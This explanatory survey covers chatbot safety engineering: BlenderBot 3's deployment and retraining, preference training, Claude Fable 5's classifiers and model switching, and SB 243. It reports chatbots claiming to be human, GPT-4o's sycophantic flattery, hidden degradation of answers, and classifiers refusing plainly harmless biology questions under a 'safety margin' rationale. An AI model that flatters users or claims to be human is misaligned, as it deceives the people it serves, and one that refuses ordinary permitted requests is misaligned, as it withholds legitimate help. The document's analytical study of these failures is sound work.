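A company can also pass the conversation to an employee, who can understand an unusual request and is not limited to prewritten replies. This is the most flexible fallback, but its cost rises with every message the filter flags. Chirpy Cardinal and Athena did not have this option.

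In the hypothetical service described earlier, the filter flags 18,900 replies a day. If each flag led to five minutes with a person, the company would need about 197 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would spend more than half their time on conversations in which the system's reply had been fine. At the filter's stricter setting, with 59,400 flags a day, the company would need about 619 people. It would probably reserve staff for a few kinds of message, such as a customer reporting a stolen card, and answer the rest with a fixed sentence or a change of subject. It would then need another classifier to recognise the messages meant for staff, and customers whose messages the classifier missed would get the fixed sentence.

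## Retraining on public use: BlenderBot 3, 2022 to 2023

Filters and fallbacks change what users see but don't stop the network from generating bad replies. Designers can instead collect a deployed system's failures and retrain the network on them. Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried this on a large scale with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Its researchers published the conversations, a count of the failures, and the results of several kinds of retraining.

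### The system Meta released

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a network of 175 billion parameters, nearly 20 times the size of the largest original BlenderBot. The new network began as OPT-175B, Meta's general text-predicting network, whose training text included Reddit discussions. It was then trained on a large collection of dialogue datasets, many written by crowd workers. Before each reply, the network determined whether to search the web or its stored notes about the user, then wrote the reply using any results.

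Meta built a two-stage system around the network, like those in the 2020 experiments. BlenderBot 2 had used baked-in safety, in which the model itself learns to change the subject, but Meta's tests suggested that a separate classifier was safer and kept the bot engaging. The classifier and a list of keywords checked every user message and every reply. If either flagged something, the bot changed the subject. It had canned replies for a few topics, including self-harm and covid. Users could also give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say why they disliked it.

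In tests without the filter, automatic tools flagged 27.8% of the network's replies in the hardest setting, where the other speaker's messages were both offensive and adversarial. They flagged 16.1% of the original BlenderBot's replies in that setting, but the new network did better than the original in the three easier settings.

Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches rather than update its parameters during conversations. This gave researchers time to remove bad data and test each new version before release.

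### The first days

Meta launched the bot on Friday 5 August, and by Monday reporters had many of its replies to report on. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that the bot had told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump was still president, and had described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". Thorbecke (2022), in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, reported that it told CNN it was alive and human. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* reports that the bot told the BBC that Meta exploits people for money.

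Most of these replies contain no rude words. The classifier had been trained on personal attacks and offensive remarks, so it was unlikely to flag a false statement about an election or a stereotype written in the style of a newspaper column. Gros and colleagues had already found that the original BlenderBot claimed to be human. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, suggested to CNN that the bot called Trump president because he was president in most of the older text it was trained on.

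Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day, but Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online. Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that Meta defended the launch. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, added a note to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that building robust systems requires public demonstrations. She also reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

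### What users and the bot wrote

The true rate of inappropriate replies was probably about ten times higher. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, containing 5.2 million messages. Crowd workers judged about 13,000 of the messages, with three people voting on each, and found 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate.

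The team also split the conversations into standard and adversarial ones. A conversation counted as adversarial if the deployed classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages.

| Share of messages judged inappropriate | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| BlenderBot 3 | 0.6% | 2.4% |

At these rates, the bot gave one inappropriate reply in every 14 standard conversations and one in every three adversarial ones, or about 30,000 over the whole period. Users marked only 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and the crowd workers saw nothing wrong with 46% of those. A company that estimates its failure rate from complaints will therefore greatly underestimate it, because most users who see a bad reply carry on or leave.

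Xu and colleagues put the adversarial or toxic share of users at about 30%, but the exact figure is 26%, and it is a share of conversations rather than users. It rises to 42% if the cut-off for counting a conversation is 2% of its messages being flagged, and to 47% if the cut-off is 1%. Because the average conversation had 23 messages, the 1% cut-off usually requires only one flag, which could be a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, about 21% of harmless 23-message conversations will contain at least one flag, but only about 2% will contain two.

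Publicity also affected who used BlenderBot 3. Before the launch, Meta had attracted a small number of users with advertisements, and few of them were hostile. After the press reports, many users wanted to argue about politics or Facebook. Meta would have learned little about these later users from a trial with the earlier ones.

### Why the classifier did badly on public conversations

Xu and colleagues tested the deployed classifier on messages from the public and then trained a new version that had some of these messages in its training data. They scored both by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are correct:

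F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 100, and a low value for either precision or recall pulls the score down.

| Test messages | Deployed classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3's public conversations | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Crowd workers' attacks on chatbots | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Messages written to fool a classifier | 86.2 | 78.7 |
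| Other offensive messages by crowd workers | 93.6 | 93.8 |

The team concluded that the public differs from crowd workers and that a classifier needs examples from the people it will be used with. That is very plausible, but two other things probably contributed to the low score of 51.4.

The deployed classifier had already checked every reply in the public data, so it had missed any unsafe reply that reached a user. Its recall on those replies was therefore zero by selection. Its overall score was presumably above zero because the test also included users' messages, which stayed in the data whether or not the classifier flagged them.

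F1 also falls when unsafe messages are rarer, even if the classifier works as well as before. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 91 if 40% of the messages are unsafe, as in the crowd workers' attacks on the original BlenderBot. If 5% are unsafe, just over half of its flags are mistakes, and its F1 is 63.

The score of 98.4 has the opposite problem, because the test included no messages chosen for getting past the retrained classifier. That classifier had not yet been used in a public chatbot, so nobody had found such messages. Its score would probably be lower on the conversations it later let through. Xu and colleagues describe performance on the older tests as similar after retraining, but the score on messages written to fool a classifier fell by 7.5 points.

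### Choosing what to learn from users

The simplest way to retrain a chatbot on its conversations is to train it to imitate them. But BlenderBot 3's users wrote inappropriate messages about nine times as often as the bot did, so a network trained to imitate the users would have learned from less civil messages than the bot's own. Xu and colleagues tried imitation on a 3-billion-parameter version. They measured quality with a reward model, which predicted whether crowd workers would call a reply good. Adding the users' messages to the training data lowered the share of replies predicted to be good from 82.9% to 79.0%, while adding the bot's own messages raised it to 84.2%.

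The team could use ratings from either the public or paid crowd workers to tell good examples from bad ones. A reward model trained on the public's 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings agreed with crowd workers' judgements 80.7% of the time. One trained on 22,928 ratings by crowd workers, about a quarter as many, agreed 88.8% of the time.

Some public ratings are also malicious. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a companion paper to the BlenderBot 3 report, estimates their effect by training a safety classifier on users' labels. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpful and 31% when half were trolls who mislabelled messages. Removing every troll would have cut the error rate to 8%. The best practical method that Shuster and colleagues report cut it to 12%. This method compares each user's labels with the predictions of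 a model trained on other data, then drops users who disagree too often and individual labels that look wrong. It works better than checking labels one at a time because trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly.

Imitation worked much better when the 3-billion-parameter network imitated only those of its earlier replies that the reward model had accepted, which brought its quality score to 90.3%. This method still left the rejected replies unused, because a network cannot learn by imitation from an example of what not to write.

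### The Cringe loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, proposed a second objective for such examples. Deleting a bad reply from the data leaves the network free to produce it anyway. The Cringe loss instead pushes down each token of the bad reply relative to another token that the network might have written in its place. Nobody has to supply the alternative. The program draws it from the network's own k most probable tokens, leaving out the bad one. If s⁻ is the network's raw score for the bad token and s⁺ its score for the alternative, the loss is

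L_Cringe = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Suppose the bad token scores 3 and the alternative scores 1. The loss is log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to about 0.13. Beyond that point there is little left to gain, so training mostly stops pushing. Good replies still go through the ordinary imitation objective, and the total is

L = L_imitation + α L_Cringe

where α sets how much the bad examples count.

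The method can run in rounds. After each round of training, the network writes new replies and a classifier labels them good or bad for the next round, so the network learns from its current mistakes. In one experiment, a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot answered toxic Wikipedia comments. A classifier judged 59.4% of its replies safe before this training, 94.5% after one round and 99.9% with further rounds. The same classifier had labelled the training replies, but Adolphs and colleagues also scored the results with Perspective, a separate toxicity scorer, and its scores supported the ranking.

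The loss depends on the network's likely tokens including some that lead to a better reply. If all of them lead to agreement with a bigot, the program will still draw its "good" alternative from among them. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the network is reasonably good to start with.

### Teaching the model when to change the subject

Adding the Cringe loss for rejected replies barely changed the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot's quality score (from 90.3% to 90.4%), although its wording became more similar to replies written by experts. It did not make the network safer. Xu and colleagues sorted the public conversations into four levels of hostility and used the retrained classifier to rate the safety of the network's new replies. At the most adversarial level, 59.8% were safe, slightly fewer than the 64.2% before retraining. The reward model's scores reflected many things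 besides safety, and some of the replies it approved may have been unsafe.

The team therefore tried several additions aimed at safety alone.

| Version (3 billion parameters) | Quality score | Safe, ordinary conversations | Safe, most adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Retrained on approved and rejected replies | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for unsafe replies | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
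| With one canned reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| With varied canned replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| With varied replies and counterexamples | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| With varied replies, counterexamples and the penalty | 88.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

Penalising unsafe replies with the Cringe loss hardly improved safety, and the network often wrote incoherent messages. It had learned what to avoid on sensitive subjects but had few examples of suitable replies.

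For baked-in safety, the team replaced each unsafe reply in the training data with a sentence saying that this seemed to be a sensitive subject and asking to talk about something else. The resulting network was safe by the classifier's count but nearly useless, because it gave the canned reply in harmless conversations too. This happened because, when one sentence is the right answer in thousands of examples, a network can lower its loss by making that sentence more likely everywhere, and nothing in the data directly penalises overusing it.

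Varying the sentence reduced the problem. A program took a name or noun from the user's last message and put it into one of several templates, so the reply mentioned the sensitive subject. The network then had to use the message to predict the reply.

The counterexamples solved most of the remaining problem. The team paired harmless conversations with the canned replies and marked these pairs as bad, so the Cringe loss made the model less likely to change the subject needlessly. In 2020, Facebook's researchers had found no setting at which BlenderBot both stayed on the subject in most Reddit conversations and hardly ever offended. By the automatic scores, the 2023 version came close to this on public conversations, because it had been trained on examples of both when to change the subject and when not to.

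The classifier that picked out the unsafe examples for training also scored the results, so these scores need some caution. If it missed a polite antisemitic remark, the network would not learn to avoid such remarks and the test would not count them. The quality score is circular in the same way, since the reward model that chose the good replies also graded the new ones. The 99.6% figure is the share of replies that this classifier labelled safe. People might have judged them differently, and a network that always changed the subject would probably have scored close to 100%.

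People did judge the full-size model, BlenderBot 3x, which had 175 billion parameters and three rounds of Cringe training. In 213 conversations, crowd workers rated 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. In the public deployment, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for BlenderBot 3. These human ratings are better evidence of improvement in ordinary use. But the team chose the 213 conversations because they were safe, and it tested the baked-in variants only on the small model, so the evidence that retraining withstands attackers still comes from the classifier.

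### Preference training

BlenderBot 3x still learned mainly by imitation, but from more carefully chosen examples. Preference training departs further from imitation because the model writes its own replies and training favours the ones people would rate highest, even if nobody in the data said anything like them.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern. It began with imitation, as GPT-3 learned from answers that paid workers had written. The workers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to give the better answer a higher score. If r_A is the score of the preferred answer and r_B the score of the other, the reward model's loss is

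log(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the same function as the Cringe loss, applied to the scores of whole answers instead of single tokens. In the last stage, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty with strength β kept the model close to where it had started. If this training works perfectly, the result is

p_new(reply) ∝ p_old(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β)

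In the made-up case from the start, 16% of human replies to a message were abusive, and imitation pushed the network towards that figure. With β = 1 and a reward 5 points lower for abuse than for civil replies, preference training pushes it towards about 0.1%. The designers can now rely on raters to recognise good behaviour, which is usually easier than finding data in which people behave as the model should. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

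Like steering, preference training makes bad replies less likely but does not rule them out. How much less likely they become depends on how well the reward model detects them.

Developers have since changed parts of the training process. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements about harmfulness with those of a language model that compared answers against written principles. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Many developers now also add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics.

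### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Preference training can exaggerate the habits of raters and users. Suppose 20% of a model's replies to a business plan are flattering, and people's ratings lead to a reward 2 points higher for flattery than for honest advice. With β = 1, the formula raises the flattering share to about 65%, whereas imitation training would have left it near 20%.

OpenAI met this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and believed that this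 and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In BlenderBot 3's data, a thumbs-up was only weak evidence that a reply was good. Crowd workers judged 89.7% of the replies that users had liked to be good, compared with 82.5% of replies that users had not rated. Thumbs-ups therefore mostly reflected something other than the quality that the workers were judging. In BlenderBot 3x, paid workers' ratings counteracted this weakness, but they could not have removed any taste for flattery that the workers shared with the public.

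In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It could undo the change quickly because it still had the previous version. It later said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good.

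## Classifiers and model switching in current chatbots: Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, learned to converse only partly by imitation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first trained it on web pages, private datasets and text from other models. It then trained the model to act as an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Paid workers helped by choosing between answers and by testing models with hostile messages. Because such training does not rule out unwanted replies, Anthropic also added safety classifiers and a fallback around the model, much as Facebook had done with BlenderBot in 2020. The fallback is usually an answer from a weaker Claude model, rather than a change of subject as in BlenderBot.

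A weaker model can serve as the substitute because Anthropic wants to prevent harms such as help with a cyberattack, which is more dangerous when it comes from a more capable model. The same reasoning would not apply to insults, which are just as rude from a small chatbot as from a large one. Anthropic offers the same network with some of the classifiers removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of vetted organisations. The public gets Fable 5, and at launch requests on the riskiest subjects went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

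### One request through the classifiers

The classifiers check every request to Fable 5, including everything the model will read to answer it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that a file, a search result or a saved memory can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing unusual. For example, if a student uploads a lecture on viruses to Claude's website and asks for a summary, the lecture itself could trigger a block.

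The classifiers look for four kinds of request:

- offensive cybersecurity work, such as writing malware
- biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon
- distillation, which means extracting the model's abilities to train a competing one
- a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips

They also monitor the reply, and can stop Fable 5 partway through a sentence.

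If a classifier flags the lecture, the website sends the same request to an Opus model. The student sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. By October 2026, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. The student can switch this feature off. A flagged message then pauses the conversation until they edit it or choose a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards and may also decline the request.

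The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The student can change it back, but the lecture is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. One flag can therefore affect many replies. If 5% of 20-message conversations contain one flag, at a random point, and nobody switches back, 0.25% of messages trigger a classifier but Opus writes about 2.6% of replies.

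### What developers receive

Companies that build their own products on Claude connect to it through an API, an interface for other programs. By default, the API does not switch models. It returns a refusal that names the category of the problem, and the developer's program must decide what to do next. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, published at launch, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warned developers to request the fallback to another model in every call, because features such as retry buttons often build their own calls and can leave the request out. A user might then get an answer to a message at first but a refusal after pressing "retry".

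Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two ways to request a fallback. The developer can let Anthropic choose the second model for each category, or name up to three models for the API to try in order. The response always identifies the model that answered. If a classifier interrupts a reply that the user is already reading, the second model continues from the text so far, so one answer may come from two models. If the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands. Anthropic recommends no fallback for attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning.

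At launch, Anthropic did not charge developers for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By the autumn, it was charging for such blocks in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction. The company said that this would disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it had measured few false positives in these categories. The charge makes it expensive to test the classifier's limits with thousands of messages, but it also applies to a biologist whose harmless request is blocked. These rules were still in place in late November 2026.

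### How often the classifiers fire

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and mistaken blocks. This figure averages over people with very different needs. Someone who uses Fable 5 to plan holidays may never see a switch, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests by Vals AI, a company that tests models, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the questions on biology and cybersecurity.

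Some of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. The day after launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question worked normally soon afterwards. NDTV Profit collected screenshots that users posted in July of similar trouble with questions about mitochondria, open problems in cancer research and how caterpillars become butterflies. Users choose which failures to post, so the screenshots don't show how common these errors were.

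Anthropic expected such errors. It set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, a policy that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Let s be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost whenever

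s × M > (1 − s) × B

which is the same as

s > B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless. If Opus answers the blocked requests instead, and this makes a mistaken block only a fifth as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. A better fallback therefore justifies a stricter filter, so users will see the fallback more often.

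Zvi defends the policy similarly in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic would not have released the network without these safeguards, so the practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all the time. This is a good argument for most users, who lost nothing compared with the previous month. It is weaker for biologists, who got Opus for most of their work anyway. He also assumes that Anthropic could not have built a more accurate classifier before the launch. The company later wrote that waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

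### A restriction that users could not see

At launch, the restriction on frontier model development worked differently from the others. Fable 5 would still answer the request rather than hand it to another model, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

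Anthropic said it was worried that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the rule automatically would avoid helping those most willing to break it. Keeping the restriction secret would presumably have made it harder to get around, since a rival would not know which requests had triggered it.

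Researchers objected immediately. *Understanding AI* reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the policy "appalling", and that others feared it would spoil academic tests of the model. Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Someone who receives a deliberately poor answer instead of a refusal may take it for the model's best work and rely on it rather than use another tool.

Hiding the restriction would also have hidden its mistakes. Anthropic asks users to report harmless requests that its classifiers block and uses the reports to correct them, but users can't report a block they don't know about. Although the restriction affected only a small share of traffic, any user with a disappointing answer could wonder whether theirs was one of the 300.

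Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after launch. In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison, it apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give developers a reason. The restriction itself remained. On 11 June the company rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in its changelog.

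### Which model did the evaluators test?

The visible switches also caused problems for evaluators. A benchmark score is supposed to describe one model, but some of the answers attributed to Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators who used it had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

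Benchmarking organizations treated the answers from Opus in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of ten tests, found that about 8% of its tasks went to Opus and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The two scores were close on its overall index, at 75.14% and 74.92%, but they were 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Opus must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions, and a reader who saw only the higher score would credit those answers to Fable 5.

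On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks in which Opus took over. The tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder or easier than the rest, so this difference does not measure the gap between the models. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks on its own.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's new rule of keeping all the model's traffic for 30 days would have exposed the private questions.

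*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that no single score would be enough, because a score measured without the classifiers describes a system that the public cannot use, and one measured with them describes a system that Anthropic can change at any time. For a customer choosing a model, the score measured with the classifiers is more useful if it is recent and covers the customer's own subject.

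### Moving the boundary

Anthropic changed the filters several times in the first six months, sometimes making them stricter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

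Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. The classifier had learned from examples based on written rules, which Anthropic also calls a constitution. The company consulted experts, rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, produced new examples from them and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) claims that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology became much less likely to trigger a switch, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

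The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own testing and measures fallbacks, not errors. Making the classifier less sensitive would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have missed more harmful requests, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful research and dual-use research, which can serve good or bad purposes. If so, the classifier did become more accurate.

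In September, the system card for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic said the safeguards were still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5. On its help page a month later, Anthropic still advised against using either Fable model for professional biology research and told users to expect frequent model switches during cybersecurity work.

By then the design had spread to other Claude models. Some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead, and dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for verification to use some models with fewer restrictions. Even a better classifier cannot always tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, because both may type exactly the same question. Verification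 adds information about who is asking, although Anthropic still has to judge applicants correctly.

### False refusals and computing cost

The classifiers descend from a system that Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests related to chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's website, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, even though they were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to limit the increase.

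Fable 5's rate of up to 5% of sessions isn't directly comparable with the 2025 system's much lower rate. The 2025 system covered one narrow subject, while Fable 5's classifiers initially covered nearly all of biology and much of cybersecurity, with a deliberately large safety margin. The 5% also includes requests that Anthropic meant to block.

Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. They report a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, and about 40 times less computation than a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. Most of the saving comes from checking traffic in two steps. A cheap check examines everything and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs c₁ per request, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share q of requests reaches the second step, the average cost is

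c₁ + q × c₂

Suppose the first check uses 0.1% as much compute as the chatbot, the second uses 25%, and 4% of requests reach the second. Together the checks add an average of 1.1% to the chatbot's compute, compared with 25% if every request went straight to the second.

The drawback is that the second classifier cannot catch harmful requests that the first one misses. If the first catches 99% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch 94%. Designers therefore set the first to flag even borderline requests and rely on the second to clear the false alarms.

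The low-compute check can be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's own activations. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Unlike the classifiers in Madotto's steering experiments, a probe does not change the reply. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 runs such a probe on every request and sends whatever the probe flags for a second check.

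### What a weaker filter cannot guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, there are harmful requests that no efficient filter examining only the input text can reliably tell from harmless ones. It also identifies a setting in which checking only the output text is equally intractable.

The proofs assume that the filter has less computing power than the model, which is the reason for using a small filter, and that it has only black-box access, meaning it cannot examine the model's internal workings. They also assume that certain mathematical problems that modern cryptography relies on are hard to solve, as most experts believe. The results show that vulnerable models can exist. They do not show that Fable 5 is one of them, or predict what share of harmful requests a particular filter will miss.

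A company therefore cannot promise that a small external filter will catch everything, however much training data it collects, though the filter may still catch nearly everything that people actually send. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent every way around its safeguards, and that it aims to make these methods slow and costly enough that it can detect them before many people use them.

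Dropping either of two assumptions might make filtering work better. A company could give the filter as much computing power as the model, but this would roughly double the cost of each reply. It could also let the filter read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probes do, so that the filter no longer treats the model as a black box. The paper concludes that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment, so safety has to come partly from inside the model. The impossibility proof does not cover probes, but that does not show they will succeed, so they still need to be tested.

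### ChatGPT's switch in sensitive conversations

Anthropic's filters mainly protect other people from what a user might do with the model. In personal conversations, the user is often the one at risk, and switching to a less capable model would not obviously help.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. A reasoning model takes more time because it works through a problem before it replies. A week earlier, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training might weaken. Switching models leaves the earlier messages in the conversation, but OpenAI expected its reasoning models to follow safety guidelines more consistently.

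Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth complained that the replies had changed without warning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This switch was shorter and less visible than the one on Claude's website, which labels the reply automatically and keeps the weaker model until the user changes it.

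A programmer mistakenly switched to Opus for one question gets a somewhat worse answer, but someone talking about a death in the family may notice a sudden change of tone and feel that the chatbot has withdrawn. Missing a sign of suicidal intent can be far worse, so the reasoning behind Anthropic's safety margin again favours switching too often. Much then depends on how well the second model responds to people who were never in danger.

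### Character.AI's withdrawal from minors

Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters that other users have created. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, had worked on LaMDA at Google. After lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide, the company introduced a separate model for minors in December 2024, with filters on both messages and replies. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat from 25 November, though they could still read their old conversations and make videos.

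This is the most complete fallback possible, because the chatbot sends no reply. It works even when a filter would have missed the danger, and no message can get around it. OpenAI's approach depends on detecting distress in each conversation, whereas Character.AI only has to identify minors. But teenagers can lie about their age, and systems that estimate age from behaviour also make errors. A misclassification can give a 16-year-old access to the adult chatbot or deny an adult the service.

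The ban also removes far more harmless conversation than a filter would. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate applied to Character.AI's teenagers, a ban would take the chatbot away from nearly 670 of them for each one who showed such signs in a given week. The rate may be much higher on a service built for emotional attachment, and suicide was only one of the harms that parents alleged. A company that doubts its filters could still reasonably choose a ban.

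Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing high costs and potential legal liabilities. The filing does not show how much the ban contributed, since the company already faced lawsuits over earlier conversations.

### What California requires

California's SB 243 was among the first laws to set rules for this kind of fallback. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes, for example, bots used only for customer service.

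An operator may let such a chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

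In practice, SB 243 requires a particular output under a particular condition. A canned reply is enough for the output, but the condition is harder to recognise. Few people in distress use the words that a keyword list would contain, so most operators will need a classifier. The law sets no minimum recall for that classifier.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. The count alone does not measure how well a system works. If 10,000 users express suicidal thoughts and a classifier catches half of them, the operator reports 5,000 referrals. An operator with only 5,000 such users would report the same number if its classifier caught them all. To tell the two apart, the state would need to know how many users each classifier missed, which an operator can estimate only by having people read a sample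 of the conversations its classifier did not flag.
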